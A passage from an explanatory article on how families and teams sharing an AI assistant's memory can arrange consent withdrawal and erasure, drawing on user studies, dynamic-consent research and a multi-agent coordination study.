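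Dana may also bring up the deleted information herself. If she says to the kitchen speaker, "Remind me to take my tablet at eight", LEDGER's standard would let the assistant remember the tablet again, since she wanted it forgotten and has now restated it. But one request for a reminder is weak evidence that she wants her relatives to be able to look it up. The assistant can set the reminder, delete it at eight and leave the suppression record in place until she asks to lift it.

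## How could a household or team arrange withdrawal in advance?

A family can settle much of this before anyone wants to leave, when nobody has a particular message to hide or a debt to prove. The agreement has to work for people who have never read the operator's help pages, so it helps to know what they think deletion does.

### What users understand

For *Erasing the Echo* (2025), Cheng and Ramokapane interviewed 20 users of Alexa or Google Home, mostly students. They also gave participants a speaker and a phone and watched them try to delete their voice recordings, delete the written transcripts and reset the speaker.

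Eleven of the 20 people had not known that these assistants store what people say as text. Thirteen first told the speaker to delete their recordings, but this worked on the first try for only four. Most of the others then found the right screen in the app. Deleting the recordings also deletes the transcripts, but 15 people did not realise they had already done both. One man, who usually left such things to his son, could not delete the transcripts.

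Twelve participants thought that deletion removed everything permanently, while eight thought that somebody could still recover the data. Sixteen expected the company to tell them more about a deletion, such as whether it had worked. Some wanted a recycle bin, and a few wanted to learn about deletion when they set up the speaker. A recycle bin would let Dana undo a mistaken deletion, but somebody else in a shared home might open it.

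Nine participants used a speaker that someone else had set up. They did about as well on the tasks as those who managed their own, but the researchers had supplied the equipment. At home, the app is typically on the phone of whoever set up the speaker, and that person may be able to see what the others ask. Cheng and Ramokapane therefore argue that better deletion by voice would help the rest of the household, including anyone living with an abusive partner.

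People are no clearer about how chatbots remember. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only for one conversation. Others thought the company trained the model on whatever they said. Still others thought the software wrote summaries and stored them separately, which is closest to how it works. Several admitted they didn't know. Someone who believes the memory ends with the conversation may well reveal more than they otherwise would.

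Participants also wanted to know what the software had inferred about them and to be able to delete those inferences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each new memory should wait until the user approves, edits or rejects it. They acknowledge that more control means more work, and that people get tired of privacy questions. In Dana's household, it is also unclear whom the software should ask. If it guesses "Dana may move out" while answering Ben, and so asks him to approve the memory, Dana still doesn't find out.

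Both studies were small, and neither examined what happens when one person withdraws from a memory that others keep using. But if young, educated users misunderstand their own data this often, a family shouldn't rely on Dana to find and delete seven items by herself.

### Choosing a level of withdrawal at the start

The simplest arrangement keeps one shared memory and offers the same levels of withdrawal as cohort studies. When Dana joins, the operator shows her what would happen to her information if she later chose no further contact, no further collection, no further use, or erasure. She picks the level that will apply if she leaves without giving other instructions. The family also agrees on which safety facts must be kept after a withdrawal and who gets a copy of joint records.

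How the operator asks for people's preferences can greatly affect how many answer. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, studied 18,212 people who took part, as couples, in an Australian genetic screening project. Participants could answer ten optional questions about future research on their samples and data. About 23% of the nearly 18,000 people who had to open a separate page to find the questions answered at least one, compared with 87% of the 86 people who reached them as part of enrolling.

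Everyone who skipped the questions had given broad consent on another page. Yet only 34% of those who answered would let commercial organisations use their samples and data, compared with 78% for universities. The people who answered may have been more selective than those who didn't, but broad consent probably covers some uses that people would have refused if asked.

During set-up, an operator should ask every adult, not just the person setting up the assistant, how withdrawal should work. It has to ask again whenever somebody moves in.

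The main drawback of this arrangement is that people choose before they know what they will want to take back. In January, Dana can't know that she will lose her job in May. Her choice should therefore be only a default. Under European law she could withdraw consent later whatever she had chosen, and holding her to a guess about her own future would be unfair.

### Changing one's mind, and coming back

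Dynamic consent lets people revise their choices whenever they like. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes an online page where research participants can allow some kinds of study and refuse others, or take a break during an illness. Software attaches these choices to the data as machine-readable rules, so anybody who receives the data also receives the limits on its use.

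In the household, Dana could let the assistant use her calendar only to plan dinners. The operator would also have to attach that limit to anything its software made from the calendar. The software would then break the rule as soon as it wrote down the guess that she may move out, and nobody would have to find that guess months later.

Kaye and colleagues expect that people who can refuse one use will be less likely to leave altogether. Critics reply that participants will tire of constant requests for consent. Kaye and colleagues answer that participants can still give broad consent once and hear nothing more if they prefer.

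The CHRIS study in northern Italy has used dynamic consent since 2011. Participants can go online or phone to change several of their choices, such as whether the study may share their data. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 22 of 13,393 participants, about 0.2%, changed anything between 2011 and 2018. In the Australian project, about 7% of the people who had made choices through its website (272 of 4,081) later changed some. They made 61% of their changes within an hour of first answering, probably while they were still on the page.

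These figures could mean that people rarely change their minds, or that they rarely log in to say so. A systematic review, *Exploring perspectives of interest‐holders on the use of health and genomic data*, gives some reason to suspect the latter. It cites a US biobank study in which interviewers asked participants again whether their next of kin should have access to their samples after their death, and 40% gave a different answer from the one they had given on joining. The finding covers only one question in one biobank, but the question is about relatives, so it is more relevant to Dana than most research on consent.

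Events also prompt people to revise their choices. Haas and colleagues found that 42 people did so within a week of getting their test results, and 43 did so after an email warned that the website would close. An operator could ask people to review their choices when something changes, such as when a new person joins or the assistant gains a new ability, and otherwise perhaps once a year.

There is little evidence that dynamic consent makes people better off. *Evaluation of CTRL*, a study of the consent software later adapted for the Australian project, found no sign that the software's users differed from other participants in trust, satisfaction or regret, though it had too little data to rule out a difference.

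The greater burden may fall on everyone else. In *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research*, a working group declined to recommend dynamic consent widely for stem cell research, predicting that scientists would avoid cells whose donors could change their minds at any time. A family might react the same way. If Dana paused her calendar every few weeks, Ben would soon write the school run on the fridge and stop asking the assistant about it.

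### Separate memories on loan

The third arrangement gives each person their own memory and lets the household's assistant read from it. In *Robust AI Personalization Controls*, Shah, South and colleagues (2025) propose a Human Context Protocol, which would let people keep their preferences in one place, allow particular AI systems to read particular parts, and revoke that permission later. They built a working prototype. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* project aims to produce a reference version that other developers can follow.

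Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a workshop report from the university's institute for human-centred AI, sets out how such a memory could work:

1. An assistant asks for information that it needs for a task.
2. A permission service checks whether the owner has allowed this kind of access, and whether the permission is temporary or lasting.
3. A filter picks out the relevant entries and removes everything else.
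4. A log records which assistant read what, and when.

The design also keeps what a person has said separate from what a model has inferred about them, and lets the person see and correct the inferences.

In this arrangement, Dana withdraws consent by ending shared access to her own assistant memory. Her messages, calendar and preferences are already stored there, so nobody has to separate them from Ben's. She can also take them with her if she moves out.

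The proposal is meant for one person dealing with many services, such as a pupil switching maths apps, and it fits a family less well. Ben's remark would be in Ben's memory, where Dana could not see or remove it. The sisters could each hold a copy of the rent agreement, but the meal plan and the temperature setting have no obvious owner, so the household would still need a small shared store. The log could show Dana that someone had asked about her medicine late at night, which she may be glad to know, but it would also record Ben's questions.

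Ending a loan doesn't delete what the assistant has already made from the borrowed information. If it had read Dana's calendar in October and saved a guess about her plans in the shared store, the guess would still be there after the loan ended. The operator would still need a provenance record to know which entries had come from Dana's information. Stanford HAI lists as an open question how a withdrawal should spread through connected tools.

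### One agent each can serve a group worse

Giving each person their own AI agent as well as their own memory has a drawback unrelated to privacy. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served a whole group with a team in which every user had a separate agent, across 77 simulated scenarios in four settings, using up to five recent models.

In the setting closest to a household, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people shared a food order or a booking. One person in each scenario made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent met the request about twice as often as the teams of agents did, even though the agents in a team could message each other.

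The main difficulty seems to have been timing. In 94 to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking. But that agent had the message in its context in only 47 to 67% of those runs. In most runs, at least one agent also changed the order in a way that went against the request.

The gap was large in other settings too. When agents shared a limited computing budget, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for a single agent. In a simulated clinic, where information about a patient sometimes arrived over several calls, the same model's teams did worse than the single agent at first. With three extra instructions to every agent, they succeeded in 95% of cases, against 84% for the single agent. Paliskara and colleagues also reran the failed food orders and bookings with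 a rule that no agent could check out until it had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the rule.

These results count against separate agents, but separate memories don't require separate agents. One household assistant could draw on four memories and still consider everyone's wishes together, although Paliskara and colleagues did not test that. The results matter most for Dana after she withdraws. If her own assistant then sends the household's assistant a message asking for a meal without nuts, the household's assistant may place the order before reading the message. It should check for such messages before it orders, and use them once without storing them.

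| Arrangement | How Dana withdraws | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory with levels | She confirms or changes the level she chose | The operator has to untangle her information afterwards |
| Dynamic consent | She changes one or more settings | More questions for her, and less certainty for the others |
| Separate memories on loan | She ends the loan | Joint information has no owner, and entries already made from the loan may remain |

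For most families, a shared memory with levels is probably the best start, because it needs the least new technology and keeps one assistant that can plan for everyone. It can also include features of the other two arrangements. Members should be able to change their level, and health information can stay in private memories from the beginning.

### Dana asks to leave

Suppose the family has set up its assistant like this. Dana chose "no further use" when she joined, but now she wants erasure.

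She can make the request by voice or on her phone, and she doesn't have to give a reason. The operator immediately stops collecting information about her and hides four items from the shared answers: her message, the profile fact, Ben's remark and the guess about her moving out. The meal plan keeps working. The operator erases nothing yet, because it doesn't know who is asking.

Next the assistant checks Dana's identity. She confirms the request through her own login, because her voice could be mistaken for Ana's. This works only if every adult received a login on joining. If the only app is on Ben's phone, Dana has to ask Ben to let her leave. The operator also needs a telephone line for people who can't manage the app, because the relative who usually helps them may be the person they want to withdraw from. Once the assistant has confirmed Dana's request, it can delete her voice ID.

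Dana then sees a preview of what will go, what will stay and why. It should include the guess that she may move out, even though she never knew about it. It can also include Ben's remark, because anyone in the family could already have looked it up in the shared memory. If Ben has private conversations that mention her, the preview should leave them out. In a family of four, even saying how many there are could start an argument about who has been talking about her, though some people would want her to know the number.

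The family agreed at the start that allergy information would be kept after a withdrawal, so the operator now keeps only the kitchen rule "no nuts" until she confirms that the others have the information elsewhere or that she no longer eats there. It is debatable whether she should be able to refuse, but keeping the rule for a few weeks seems justified because it names nobody and affects her so little.

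### Telling the others, and clearing up

Ana needs to know that the rent agreement is moving to a place only she and Dana can open. Ben needs to know that his remark is leaving the shared memory and that he can save it privately. Neither needs to know what Dana erased. The messages can say that a member has changed their settings and list only what the recipient has to do.

People will disagree about when to send these messages. Ana could fairly ask for notice before anything she relies on changes, but someone preparing to leave an abusive partner needs the others not to know. Dana should therefore be able to delay the notice, as long as the operator erases no joint record in the meantime. The delay won't keep her withdrawal secret for long, because the family will notice that the assistant has stopped answering questions about her.

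The operator should switch on the suppression record first, or the software could make the same guess again. The operator then deletes whatever it had built on the guess, rewrites the family's summaries from the remaining sources and asks the household to choose a new evening temperature.

| Item | What happens to it | Where people may differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Message about the antidepressant | Erased after a short hold | Whether there should be a hold |
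| 2. Profile fact | Erased with the message | The same |
| 3. Ben's remark | Leaves the shared memory; Ben may keep it privately | Whether Ben may keep it at all |
| 4. "May move out" | Erased, with anything built on it | Little, since Ana can ask her sister |
| 5. Rent agreement | Only Ana and Dana can open it | How long it should stay |
| 6. Nut-free meal plan | Becomes "no nuts", without a name | Whether Dana can refuse |
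| 7. 20 degrees | Deleted; the household chooses again | Whether so small a matter is worth the trouble |

During the hold, which lasts perhaps a week, the operator hides the first two items from everyone in the house but does not yet destroy them. This protects Dana if somebody pressured her into the request or got hold of her login. But it also keeps her health information on the company's computers for another week, and the law requires erasure without undue delay. A short hold seems the better choice if the operator explains it beforehand and only Dana can cancel the erasure.

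Finally, the operator sends a confirmation to Dana's phone, because the kitchen speaker would announce it to the whole room. The message lists what the operator erased, what it kept and for how long, and when the last backup copies will expire. It describes the erased items in general terms, since "we have deleted the fact that you take an antidepressant" would create another record of that fact. It should also mention what nobody can undo, such as answers that her relatives have already heard. Before sending the message, the operator should check that the items are gone by searching the stored files directly, not just by asking the assistant.

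### If Dana comes back

Dana may want to rejoin in the spring. The operator can't restore what it erased, so she would start with an empty record and make her choices again. If she had stayed with "no further use", her items would still be in storage and she could bring back the ones she wanted, much as Melham and colleagues proposed for biobanks. People who are unsure should know about this difference before they choose erasure.

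Only Dana can lift the suppression record, and she must pass another identity check first. Her return doesn't move Ben's private note back into the shared memory, because she has agreed to share only her own information and Ben hasn't agreed to share the note.

While she was away, Ben may have used the assistant to plan a surprise for her birthday, or asked it for advice about her, assuming she couldn't look it up. So by default she should see only what the household adds after she rejoins, plus whatever the others choose to show her.

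### When an employee leaves a team

The same steps apply when one of five colleagues resigns, but most of the steps have to happen before her last day, while she can still log in. She should see the preview before her manager does, because it may include a medical appointment she mentioned.

Instead of the household's safety exceptions, the team's plan lists the work records that the employer moves to its other systems, such as the departing employee's invoice approval and product test. Her colleagues are told which tasks need a new owner, such as the report she had promised for Friday. The employer then deletes the appointment and the guess that she was looking for another job, and has the software rewrite the team's summaries without them. The confirmation should go to her personal email address, since the company will close her work account.

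Colleagues may disagree about knowledge she never properly wrote down, such as how she calmed a difficult customer. The team has good reason to want it, and some of it was part of her paid work. The fairest solution is probably for her to write a handover note herself, so the assistant doesn't have to assemble one from everything she said.
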